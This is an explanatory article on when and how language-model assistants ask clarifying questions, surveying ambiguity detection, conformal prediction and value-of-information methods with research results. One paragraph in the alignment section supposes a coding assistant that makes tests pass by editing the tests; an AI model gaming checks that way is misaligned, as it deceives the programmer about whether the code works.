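# Language Models That Ask Clarifying Questions

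## What makes a request ambiguous, and why models tend to guess

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks a user before acting, because the answer may change what the assistant does. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can ask such questions but have seldom done so unprompted. More often they pick one plausible meaning of a request and act on it. A wrong guess does little harm when a user wants a fact and can ask again, but it does more when the assistant buys tickets, sends messages and edits files.

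Suppose a user types "Book me a flight to San Jose on Friday", and 70% of the people who would send these words mean San Jose, California, while 30% mean San Jose, Costa Rica. (I invented these figures to make the trade-offs easy to work out.) Each destination is a *reading* of the request, or one possible interpretation. The user's *intent* is what the user wants, which the assistant cannot observe directly. A request is *ambiguous* when it fits two or more readings that call for different responses.

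The condition about different responses matters because every request leaves something out. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. Whether a request is ambiguous also depends on context. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) uses the question "What size is that jacket?", which is ambiguous in a room full of jackets but clear in a room with one. Similarly, the San Jose request is hardly ambiguous if the user's calendar shows a Friday meeting in Silicon Valley.

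*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous factual questions by what is unclear: the time, the identity of someone or something, the version of a work, the scope, the meaning of the words, or the region. "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. San Jose is a case of unclear identity, since two places share the name, and "Friday" is unclear about time if the user writes on a Friday morning. Some researchers distinguish ambiguous requests from *underspecified* ones, which merely omit a detail, such as the departure airport. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice because each way of filling in the missing detail is a reading of the request, so it is simplest to treat underspecified requests as one kind of ambiguous request.

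The same problem arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, because an instruction or a set of training examples often fits more than one rule. Suppose a programmer tells a coding assistant to make sure all the tests pass. Both "repair the code when a test fails" and "change the test when it fails" fit that instruction. A model that follows the second rule has inferred the wrong task, however competently it carries that task out. Greater programming skill would not show the model which rule is intended, because only the programmer knows. If the model has considered both rules, it can find out with one question, "May I edit the tests?"

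### Four ways to respond

An assistant that receives the San Jose request can *guess*, which means acting on one reading without checking it. If it always buys the ticket to California, it will be right for seven in ten users. The rest will discover the mistake when they read the confirmation, or later, and have to send a correction.

It can also *state an assumption and proceed*: "I'm booking San Jose, California. Tell me if you meant Costa Rica." The user can check this quickly, and it works well when the action is easy to undo. If the fare is non-refundable, the user's correction comes too late unless the assistant waits for a reply before paying, which amounts to asking a question.

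A third option is to *cover several readings*, for instance by listing Friday fares to both cities. This suits searches and short factual answers, but not bookings, because the user wants only one ticket. The assistant can also *ask*, "California or Costa Rica?", but then every user has to go through one more exchange, including the 70% for whom the guess would have been right.

Chat models in particular seem to handle ambiguity by giving more than the user asked for. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of conversations with chat assistants and classed 45% of the assistants' turns as overresponses, meaning replies that contain more than the user reasonably asked for. The share was 5% in a comparison set where a person played the assistant. They treat overresponding as an inefficient way to lower the risk of a misunderstanding,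 because the user gets several possible answers and has to find the right one.

### Three conditions that look alike

When a model gives a vague, wrong or inconsistent reply, the request may be ambiguous, the model may lack knowledge, or the user may not have decided what they want yet. These causes call for different remedies, but the reply alone does not show which one is responsible.

If a request is ambiguous, the user has the missing information and the assistant can get it by asking. But if the assistant doesn't know which airlines fly to Costa Rica on Fridays, it should look that up, because asking the user won't help. Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions, but only from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that the gain on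 ambiguous questions is limited because no passage can supply the user's missing intent.

Other users have not yet decided what they want. Someone who wants a warm weekend away and has vaguely heard of San Jose may answer "Which San Jose?" with "I don't know, which is nicer?" Prices, flight times and a few sample itineraries would help this user more, and so would broader questions about what they like. Questioning a person to learn what they want across many cases is called *preference elicitation*.

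Benchmarks do not always separate these conditions. One category in RIFTS, a test set that Shaikh and colleagues built from real chat logs, covers requests after which the user will probably need to correct the model. It includes code snippets with no instruction attached, which clearly need a question, and a request to predict a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion, where the problem is more likely that the model has no current information. The scoring rewards a clarifying question in both cases.

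### Early work on asking

The idea that software should weigh asking against acting is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for systems that share the initiative with their users. They include taking account of uncertainty about a user's goals, and using dialogue to resolve important uncertainties while considering the downside of bothering the user needlessly.

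Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for the Microsoft Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, opened the calendar and drafted an appointment if it was high, and asked the user if it was in between. An unwanted question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but a wanted action is better without a question first, so asking is the best choice at middling probabilities. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is deep in other work, an unwanted action does more harm, so the probability should be higher before the system acts. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it displayed the whole week, which Horvitz called "doing less" but doing it correctly.

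LookOut decided whether to ask, but it had very few questions to choose from. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) addresses how to choose the question. In its example, a person on a help forum cannot configure a setting on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the answer will probably be useful and the person can probably give it. Asking about the make of the wifi card would be irrelevant. Asking whether the person runs one exact version on one exact type of processor is too narrow, since the helper would learn very little from a "no". Rao and Daumé collected about 77,000 forum posts, each with a clarifying question and its answer, and trained a model to rank candidate questions by how useful the answer was likely to be.

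They also recruited experts to judge 500 of the posts and found that there is rarely one right question. Two experts seldom agreed on the single best candidate question (their chance-corrected agreement was 0.15, where 1 is perfect). But one expert's favourite was usually acceptable to the other, and agreement rose to 0.87 by that looser standard.

The following year, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in web search in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*. Their data set, Qulac, divides 198 search queries into 762 more specific needs, since two people who type "dinosaur", for example, may want different pages. It also supplies the answer that a person with each need would give to each clarifying question. With the original query alone, the top result was relevant 18% of the time. Adding the best available question and its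 answer raised this to 38%, while adding the worst lowered it to 15%. Only a system that knew the answers in advance could reach these limits. Their trained model for selecting questions reached 27%, a fair part of the possible improvement.

### How often people and models check

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early comparison between people and chat models. "Grounding" is a linguistics term for the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. They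 then used GPT-4 to label both versions for clarifying questions, follow-up questions (which seek more information without signalling confusion) and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

| Conversations | Clarifying questions, people | Clarifying questions, GPT-3.5 | Follow-up questions, people | Follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 3.05% | 0% | 27.87% | 10.78% |
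| English lessons | 3.77% | 0.57% | 12.04% | 11.56% |
| Persuasion | 0.28% | 0% | 8.18% | 1.66% |

*Share of messages that contain each act, from Shaikh and colleagues' 2023 study.*

They found that the model was on average 77.5% less likely than people to produce one of these acts. This figure needs careful interpretation because it gives acknowledgements the same weight as questions, and people themselves asked clarifying questions in fewer than 4% of messages. The model was also playing a therapist or a teacher, which is quite different from booking a flight. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the results don't show how current assistants behave.

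Another result from the study has held up better. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its rate of follow-up questions in the support conversations rose from about 11% to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. An instruction to ask can therefore make a model that asks too rarely ask too often. Even with the instruction, GPT-3.5's questions rarely came where the human supporter had asked one.

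A low rate of clarifying questions is weak evidence that models ask too little. In the 2025 study of real chat logs, chat assistants asked for clarification in 2% of turns and their users did so in 6%, which the abstract describes as models clarifying three times less often than humans. But the users had long and sometimes confusing replies to make sense of. In the set where people played the assistant, mostly for bookings and similar errands, those people also clarified in only 2% of turns.

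Users of chat models directly corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% when the assistant was a person. Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks differ between the data sets, so the models' behavior does not explain the whole gap. Still, an 18% correction rate suggests that the models were not guessing well.

### Why chat models lean towards answering

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a chat model usually goes through two more stages. In the first, *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example replies. In the second, *preference training*, raters compare alternative replies to the same conversation, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Both stages usually optimize the next reply without considering how the conversation would continue.

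Ten raters might compare two replies to the San Jose request: a confirmed booking to California, and the question "California or Costa Rica?" If seven of them have California in mind, those seven will mostly prefer the booking because it finishes the job. The other three will prefer the question, so the booking wins the vote. If the raters could answer the question and see what followed, all ten could get the right ticket. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) describes this, as speculation, as a bias towards "complete but presumptuous answers", and proposes preference labels based on how the conversation goes one turn later.

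The 2023 grounding study has some direct evidence for this. In UltraFeedback, a widely used synthetic preference dataset, questions appeared in 18.4% of the rejected examples but only 13.8% of the preferred ones. Shaikh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at ten points during each stage of training. They compared the timing of its clarifying questions, follow-ups and acknowledgements with a human supporter's. Imitating example replies made no clear difference to how well the timing matched, but preference training made the match steadily worse. Clarifying questions made up less than 1% of messages both before and after preference training, which was too few to tell whether it also made them rarer.

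Preference training is probably not the only cause. Shaikh and colleagues, in their later study, point to work showing that models tend to follow instructions even before they are trained to, perhaps because their pretraining text contains so many examples of instructions being followed. Models also guess when they are able to recognize the ambiguity. Su and Cardie found that models which often label a question as ambiguous when told to judge it still ask about it in at most about 5% of their ordinary replies, though the models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

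## Detecting that a request is ambiguous

An assistant has to tell ambiguous requests, such as the San Jose booking, from clear ones before it acts. The usual approach is to score each request by how likely a clarifying question is to help, and to ask one if the score is high enough. Methods differ in what they measure and how many times they run the model. The number of runs matters because the detector has to check every request, including the clear ones.

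### Where the labels come from

To test a detector, researchers need requests that people have already labeled ambiguous or clear. Much of this work relies on the data set from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), for which crowdworkers looked for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google.

The workers could search only English Wikipedia. If they found several answers, they wrote a lightly edited version of the question for each, so that each version had only one answer. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" looks clear but has two answers, because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. For each of the roughly 4,000 development and test questions, two workers did this separately, and a third checked and merged their lists unless they already matched. Each training question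 had one worker, and nobody checked the result.

More than half of the checked questions had several answers, compared with 47% of the training questions. Min and colleagues presume that a worker alone misses some readings, which would mean the measured rate of ambiguity depends partly on how hard people look. In a sample of 100 ambiguous questions, the most common cause was an unclear event (39%). For example, a question about when two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry has two answers, because they marry informally in one season and legally in another.

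Some of AmbigQA's labels are also wrong. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" AmbigQA labels this question ambiguous because workers rewrote it for 2014, 2016 and 2017, but "latest" already means the current version. Tang and colleagues also found missing interpretations and factual errors, and compiled a corrected set of 100 questions.

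Even when a request is correctly labeled ambiguous, asking the user to clarify may not be worthwhile. For example, most people who ask when a Harry Potter film came out probably don't mean the premiere.

### Asking the model to classify the request

The detector that takes the least compute is a true-or-false prompt, which needs one short model call per request. *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) gives a GPT-3 model five sample questions, each labeled True or False for whether it is ambiguous, followed by the new question. The score is the probability that the model's next word is "True". If the score is high, another prompt makes the model write a clarifying question. Otherwise, the model answers directly.

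Kuhn and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs of trivia questions. They made the ambiguous half by removing a detail, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second language model, which could see the original question, played the user and answered any clarifying questions.

GPT-3 alone answered 34% of the mixed set of clear and ambiguous questions correctly. Instructing it to ask when a question was ambiguous raised this only to 37.5%, because it still rarely asked. CLAM reached 54.8%, but a system that asked about every question reached 53.5%, so the main benefit of CLAM's detector was avoiding needless clarifying questions. When Kuhn and colleagues cut the credit by a fifth for correct answers that followed a needless question, the always-ask system dropped to 48%, while CLAM's score barely changed.

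The trivia pairs used by Kuhn and colleagues were an easy test because the wording itself shows the ambiguity, as when "she" appears with no name before it. "Book me a flight to San Jose" looks complete, so a classifier can flag it only if the model has learned that two cities share the name. Kuhn and colleagues chose the trivia pairs partly because the AmbigQA dataset requires so much factual knowledge.

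### Sampling answers and measuring disagreement

A different approach is to run the request several times, with some randomness in the model's word choice, and see whether the results agree. Suppose an assistant drafts ten bookings for San Jose, and seven go to California and three to Costa Rica. *Entropy* turns this split into a number. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and for probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it equals

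H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For San Jose, this gives −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7) − (0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits. If all ten drafts had been about San Jose, California, the entropy would be zero. An even split would give 1 bit, the maximum for two readings, and a split of 95 to 5 would give 0.29 bits.

This method requires generating ten complete answers instead of one, then grouping those with the same meaning, since "SJC" and "San Jose, California" should count as one destination.

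Samples also disagree when the model has not reliably learned a fact. Suppose a user asks in which year the main airport in San José, Costa Rica, opened. The request has one reading, but a model that has learned the answer imperfectly might give one year seven times and another three times. The entropy is again 0.88 bits, although the user has nothing to clarify. Conversely, a model whose training data mentioned only the Californian San José will draft the same booking ten times, giving an entropy of zero even though the booking request is still ambiguous.

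Researchers call uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge *epistemic* and uncertainty that comes from the input itself *aleatoric*. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) argues that sampling methods mix the two, and that they also pick up harmless differences between answers, such as wording or level of detail. In contrast, "What is the capital of Georgia?" has two answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, that cannot both suit the same user. The paper proposes looking for logical conflict between valid answers, and taking the candidate answers from retrieved evidence rather than from the model's memory.

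### Simulating the user's reply

Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, try to separate ambiguity from ignorance by sampling what the user might mean instead of what the answer might be. Their method, Intent-Sim, has four steps:

1. The model reads the request and writes the clarifying question it considers most likely, such as "Which San Jose do you mean?"
2. The model then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
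3. A smaller model groups the replies that mean the same thing.
4. The entropy of the groups is the score.

In one example, the request is "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?" and the clarifying question is whether the user means awards won or nominations. Eight in ten simulated users mean awards won, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. The model can produce this score without being able to give either number correctly, so gaps in its factual knowledge affect the result less.

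Intent-Sim generates one question and ten replies per request, and Zhang and Choi report that grouping the replies adds very little computation. The replies are usually short, so for a long task this should take less computation than drafting ten complete answers. But the simulated users reflect only the model's idea of what people want. The score also depends on the question from the first step. If the model asks "Morning or evening?" about the San Jose flight, the entropy will reflect uncertainty about the departure time rather than the city.

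To compare detectors, Zhang and Choi gave each one a *question budget*. The detector scores every input, and the system may ask only about the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30%. GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions and the users' answers from the data sets' own annotations, so the test measured how well each detector chose when to ask, not the quality of the questions. With a 30% budget, a detector that picked inputs at random would get about 30% of the improvement from asking about every input.

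They ran this test on three tasks. The first was question answering, with questions from AmbigQA. The second was translation, using English sentences written to have two French translations, such as "There, on the trunk", where "trunk" could mean part of a car or a large box. The third was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The examples came from *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), for which linguistics students marked the possible readings and wrote a clearer version of each. For example, if a cake was so dry that it was like eating sand, it follows that the cake was inedible if "inedible" means unpleasant to eat, but not if it means unsafe.

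A good detector has to find inputs that the model gets wrong without clarification but would get right with it. Many errors remain even after clarification. When GPT-3 received clarification on every ambiguous question in the AmbigQA test, its accuracy rose from 52% to 62%, so it still got more than a third of them wrong. Llama 2 got worse at translation with clarification, which Zhang and Choi attribute to its poor French.

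The table compares Intent-Sim with sampled answers. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random input that would benefit from a clarifying question above a random one that wouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task and model | AUROC, sampled answers | AUROC, Intent-Sim | Share of possible gain at a 30% budget, sampled answers | Share of possible gain at a 30% budget, Intent-Sim |
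|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 0.531 | 0.512 | 30% | 24% |
| Inference, Llama 2 7B | 0.467 | 0.531 | 19% | 15% |
| Inference, Llama 2 13B | 0.525 | 0.544 | 27% | 32% |
| Questions, GPT-3 | 0.625 | 0.628 | 49% | 49% |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.501 | 36% | 26% |
| Questions, Llama 2 13B | 0.552 | 0.570 | 28% | 37% |

*Results from Zhang and Choi's comparison.*

Zhang and Choi conclude that Intent-Sim consistently outperforms the alternatives. It had the best AUROC of the four methods they tried in four of the six rows of their results table, but the scores are close to chance. With a 30% budget, Intent-Sim beat random selection in only three rows. With a 10% budget it did so in five, so it seems more useful for finding a few very ambiguous inputs than for ranking all of them. The practical difference was small even in the best case, GPT-3 on questions with a 30% budget,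 where Intent-Sim brought accuracy to 57.0% and asking when the model's own answer had a low probability brought it to 56.3%. All three models tested are now old, and a stronger model may simulate users better.

### Ambiguous for which model?

Tang and colleagues argue that the labels are part of the difficulty. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. A model has to choose between these answers only if it knows both films. They call the number of valid answers to a question *world ambiguity* and the number of those answers that a given model can produce *model ambiguity*.

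CircleClar estimates model ambiguity by first prompting the model six times to list every plausible answer to a question. For each candidate answer, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer is correct, then answers the rewritten question ten times. CircleClar keeps the candidate if it appears at least six times. If the model has learned about the 1967 film, it will keep answering Sterling Holloway, while a name it made up will probably not reach six.

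If no answers survive, the assistant should admit that it doesn't know. If one survives, it should answer, and if two or more survive, it should ask a clarifying question. With two candidates, the whole procedure takes 28 calls, plus extra calls to group and compare answers, which is a lot for a single question. Stronger models may not need it. On the corrected AmbigQA questions, GPT-5.5 was scored on how well its list matched the answers it could give. It scored 68.9 out of 100 with CircleClar and 68.5 when it simply listed the plausible answers once. Smaller models gained much more from the checking.

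If ambiguity depends on the model, a test set can't have one fixed label per question, and a designer who replaces the model has to measure ambiguity again. When Tang and colleagues scored older detectors, including Intent-Sim, against model-dependent labels, most performed near chance. But this comparison favours CircleClar, because they built the labels with a stricter version of the rewrite-and-answer check that CircleClar uses, while the older detectors were designed for a different target.

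*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* rejects definitions of ambiguity that depend on what the model knows, because a detector's output would then change with every update to the model. Such definitions can also leave users with the wrong booking. Suppose an assistant has only heard of San Jose, California, but three in ten users who ask for a ticket to San Jose mean a different city. Under such a definition, the assistant would book without asking, and those users would get the wrong ticket. The request was ambiguous even though the model didn't know enough to ask a useful question, and a quick search would have turned up the other city.

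Tang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their count, which leaves out readings that the model recognizes but cannot answer, such as a second film whose cast it cannot list. An assistant with a search tool should often ask in these cases, since it can look up the cast once the user specifies the film. Although model ambiguity is a good guide to what a model can do from memory, it is therefore a poor guide to what the model should do when it has other ways to find the answer.

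### Turning a score into a decision

A question budget works on a batch of inputs, but a live assistant receives requests one at a time and needs a fixed cut-off. The simplest way to choose one is to try different cut-offs on past requests with known intents and keep the one that works best. With a cut-off of 0.5 bits, the assistant would ask about San Jose at 0.88 bits but would book without asking if the split were 95 to 5. The right cut-off depends on how the burden of a question compares with the harm of a mistake. A cut-off chosen this way doesn't guarantee how often the assistant will be right.

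*Conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that turns uncertain scores into sets of options, offers such a guarantee. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

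KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps, then adds a fifth option, "none of these". It presents the five options as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model gives to each option's letter. These probabilities may be very inaccurate, so Ren and colleagues collected 400 practice scenarios in which they knew the correct option.

Suppose the designer wants the robot to succeed 85% of the time. In the basic method, KnowNo takes the probability that the model gave to the correct option in each of the 400 scenarios, and sets a threshold at the highest level that at least 341 of them reach (85% of 401, rounded up). In a new scenario, it keeps every option at or above that threshold. The robot acts if only one option remains, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

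For the San Jose request, both California (0.7) and Costa Rica (0.3) clear a bar of 0.25, so the assistant asks, but only California clears a bar of 0.4, so the assistant books. A designer who wants 95% success needs a lower bar, so more options qualify and the assistant asks more often.

The guarantee assumes that the new scenario comes from the same source as the practice ones. Its correct option is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 401, so it clears the bar at least 341 times in 401, or just over 85%. When it does, either it is the only option left or the person picks it. Ren and colleagues set the bar slightly lower, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the practice sets they might have drawn. For tasks with several steps, they judge each practice run by the step with the lowest confidence.

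The guarantee covers the average over many scenarios, which leaves room for a robot that does well on easy instructions and badly on one particular type. It also rests on several assumptions:

- New requests come from the same distribution as the practice ones.
- The person always gives the right answer when the robot asks.
- The text given to the model describes everything relevant in the scene.
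- The robot can carry out the step it has chosen.

The last of these assumptions failed in Ren and colleagues' kitchen trials. With a target of 85%, KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76%. For a chat assistant, the first assumption is probably the hardest to meet. If the practice requests came mostly from California and the service then opens in Costa Rica, the old bar no longer guarantees the target success rate.

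The guarantee doesn't limit the number of questions either, so an assistant that asked every time would satisfy it. In the kitchen trials, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time, compared with 81% for a simpler method that planned equally well. A worse model can still meet the target by asking people for help more often. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the options labelled D and E, planning success stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%.

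KnowNo needs only two model calls to run, one to propose options and another to choose among them. Most of the effort goes into labelling examples beforehand. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

All these methods detect ambiguity in a separate step. The models that Su and Cardie tested seldom took the simpler approach of asking about a request when they recognized it as ambiguous. The test used 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA. Each model judged whether the questions were ambiguous in one run and answered them in another. Another model, GPT-5-nano, checked the answers for clarifying questions. These are the results for six of the ten models.

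| Model | Labels ambiguous questions as ambiguous | Labels clear questions as ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about them when given retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
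| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

*The first three columns of figures are without retrieved text.*

Models label questions ambiguous far more often than they ask about them, but these labels are often wrong. Qwen2.5-14B labeled 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Even GPT-4.1 labeled half of the clear questions ambiguous. An assistant that relied on these labels to decide when to ask would often bother users with unnecessary questions. The few times the models did ask, they were no better at picking out the ambiguous questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

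The prompt also included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages questions, so the models may ask more often in open conversation. CLAM's results suggest that changing the instructions might not be enough, because GPT-3 rarely asked clarifying questions even when prompted to.

When given Wikipedia passages, the models asked even fewer clarifying questions. Averaged over the ten models, the rate on ambiguous questions fell from 1.2% to 0.4%, although for several models the difference was only two or three questions. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't use them to look for other readings. But their figures also show that the passages made nine of the ten models better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o, for example, labelled fewer ambiguous questions as ambiguous (62%, down from 80%),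 but the share of clear questions it mislabelled as ambiguous fell further, from 62% to 36%. A system that looks things up before it answers can therefore use the retrieved text to detect ambiguity better, provided that it doesn't rely on the model's default reply to decide whether to ask.

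## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

A detector's score measures how uncertain a request is, but not how much a mistake would matter. An assistant with a fixed cut-off would treat requests for a flight to San Jose and for the weather there alike if users making each request were split in the same proportions between two cities of that name. But a wrong forecast wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while a wrong ticket may cost hundreds of dollars.

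### The value of information

Decision theorists worked out how to combine uncertainty and stakes in the 1960s, for problems such as whether an experiment is worth running. The *value of information* of a question is the average improvement in the outcome that its answer would bring:

value of information = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

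"Expected" means averaged over the possible readings, weighted by how likely each one is. The assistant should ask only if the value of information outweighs the burden of asking, which includes the user's effort in reading and replying and the delay to the task. This burden is greater when one person has to answer several assistants at once.

For the San Jose request, suppose that a right booking is worth 10 points to the user, a wrong non-refundable booking is worth −20, and asking a question subtracts 1. (These figures are invented too.) Booking California now is right for 70% of users, so it is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average. If the assistant asks first, it always books the right city, which is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points. The value of information is the 10 points for a right booking minus the 1 point for booking now, or 9 points. This is far more than the 1 point lost by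 asking, so the assistant should ask.

Now suppose the user can change a wrong booking for a small fee, so a wrong booking is still worth 8. Booking California now is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, and asking is still worth 9. The value of information has dropped to 0.6, so the assistant should book without asking.

| | Non-refundable ticket | Changeable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
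| Act now | 1 | 9.4 |
| Ask first | 9 | 9 |
| Value of information | 9 | 0.6 |
| Probability above which guessing is better | 0.97 | 0.5 |

The last row gives the break-even probabilities. If the more likely city has probability p, booking the non-refundable ticket is worth 10p − 20(1 − p). This equals 9, the value of asking, when p is 29/30, or about 0.97, so even an assistant that is 95% sure of California should ask. For the changeable ticket, the break-even probability is 0.5. The more likely of two cities always has a probability of at least 0.5, so asking is never better than booking that ticket.

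When a question would settle what the user meant and the alternative is to guess, the assistant should ask if the probability of a wrong guess, multiplied by the difference in value between a right and a wrong outcome, is greater than the cost of the question. For San Jose, the probability of a wrong guess is 0.3, so the assistant should ask if that difference is more than about 3.3 times the cost of a question. A designer can often judge this without exact values. Asking is clearly justified before booking a non-refundable ticket, but probably not before giving a weather forecast.

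If the assistant's probabilities are right, an answer can't make the expected result worse, because the assistant could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. An answer is useful only if it could change what the assistant does. If the assistant would book the same seat for business travellers and holidaymakers, asking why the user is travelling only adds to the user's work.

### Estimating the value with a language model

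A real assistant has to estimate these probabilities and values for requests nobody has seen before. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes REVOIR, a method that uses a language model for every part of the estimate. The paper treats the conversation as an *assistance game*, in which the user and the assistant want the same outcome but only the user knows what it is.

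One of the questions they tested was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. For a question like this, REVOIR works as follows:

1. **It guesses the intent.** The model lists up to five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR rescales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
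2. **It estimates the value of acting.** The model drafts a reply and scores how well that reply would serve a user with each intent. The weighted average of these scores is the value of replying now.
3. **It estimates the value of asking.** The model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it plays a user with each of the five intents and answers the question, which gives 25 simulated answers. After each answer it updates the weights, drafts a new reply and scores that. REVOIR averages the scores for each question and subtracts the cost of the messages.
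4. **It compares the two.** If the best question has a higher value than the reply, REVOIR asks it, and otherwise it sends the reply. When the user answers, it returns to the first step.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the total expected result after an answer, rather than the improvement over acting now. This doesn't change the decision, because they then compare that result with the value of acting now.

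REVOIR also allows for users who correct a wrong reply. Acting can then bring information too, so the method adds a second term to the value of acting. This term is the chance of a correction multiplied by the difference between the value of a second attempt and the cost of the correction. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction at 1 minus the largest weight, which is 0.3 for San Jose. The changeable ticket works the same way, with 7 points from users whose booking was right and 0.3 × 8 from those who have to change it. The chance of a correction is a rough estimate, because it is the same for a reply that names one Santa as for a reply that names both.

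The experiments also penalize messages in an unusual way. On the factual questions, a message incurs no penalty until it exceeds a word limit, which in the main runs was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. A short question like "California or Costa Rica?" would therefore incur none. Because the penalty depends only on length, a designer who cares about interruptions would need to add a fixed penalty per question.

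### Results on factual questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, each with a list of the user's possible intents. GPT-4o-mini played a user with one of these intents and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the assistant's first answer was final, and in the other, the user could correct it up to five times.

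They compared REVOIR with several alternatives that used the same underlying model. ReAct, a common prompting method, has the model write down a thought and then choose an action, in this case to ask or to answer. Another method asks until the entropy of the weights falls below a tuned threshold. REIGN differs from REVOIR only in valuing a question by its *expected information gain*, the average drop in entropy that an answer would bring. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested.

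| Method | Questions (answer final) | Correctness (answer final) | Questions (corrections allowed) | Corrections | Correctness (corrections allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 0 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.54 |
| REIGN, lowest word limit | 2.0 | 0.53 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| REIGN, highest word limit | 9.1 | 0.54 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
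| REVOIR, lowest word limit | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, highest word limit | 5.6 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.56 |

*Averages per conversation, from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues.*

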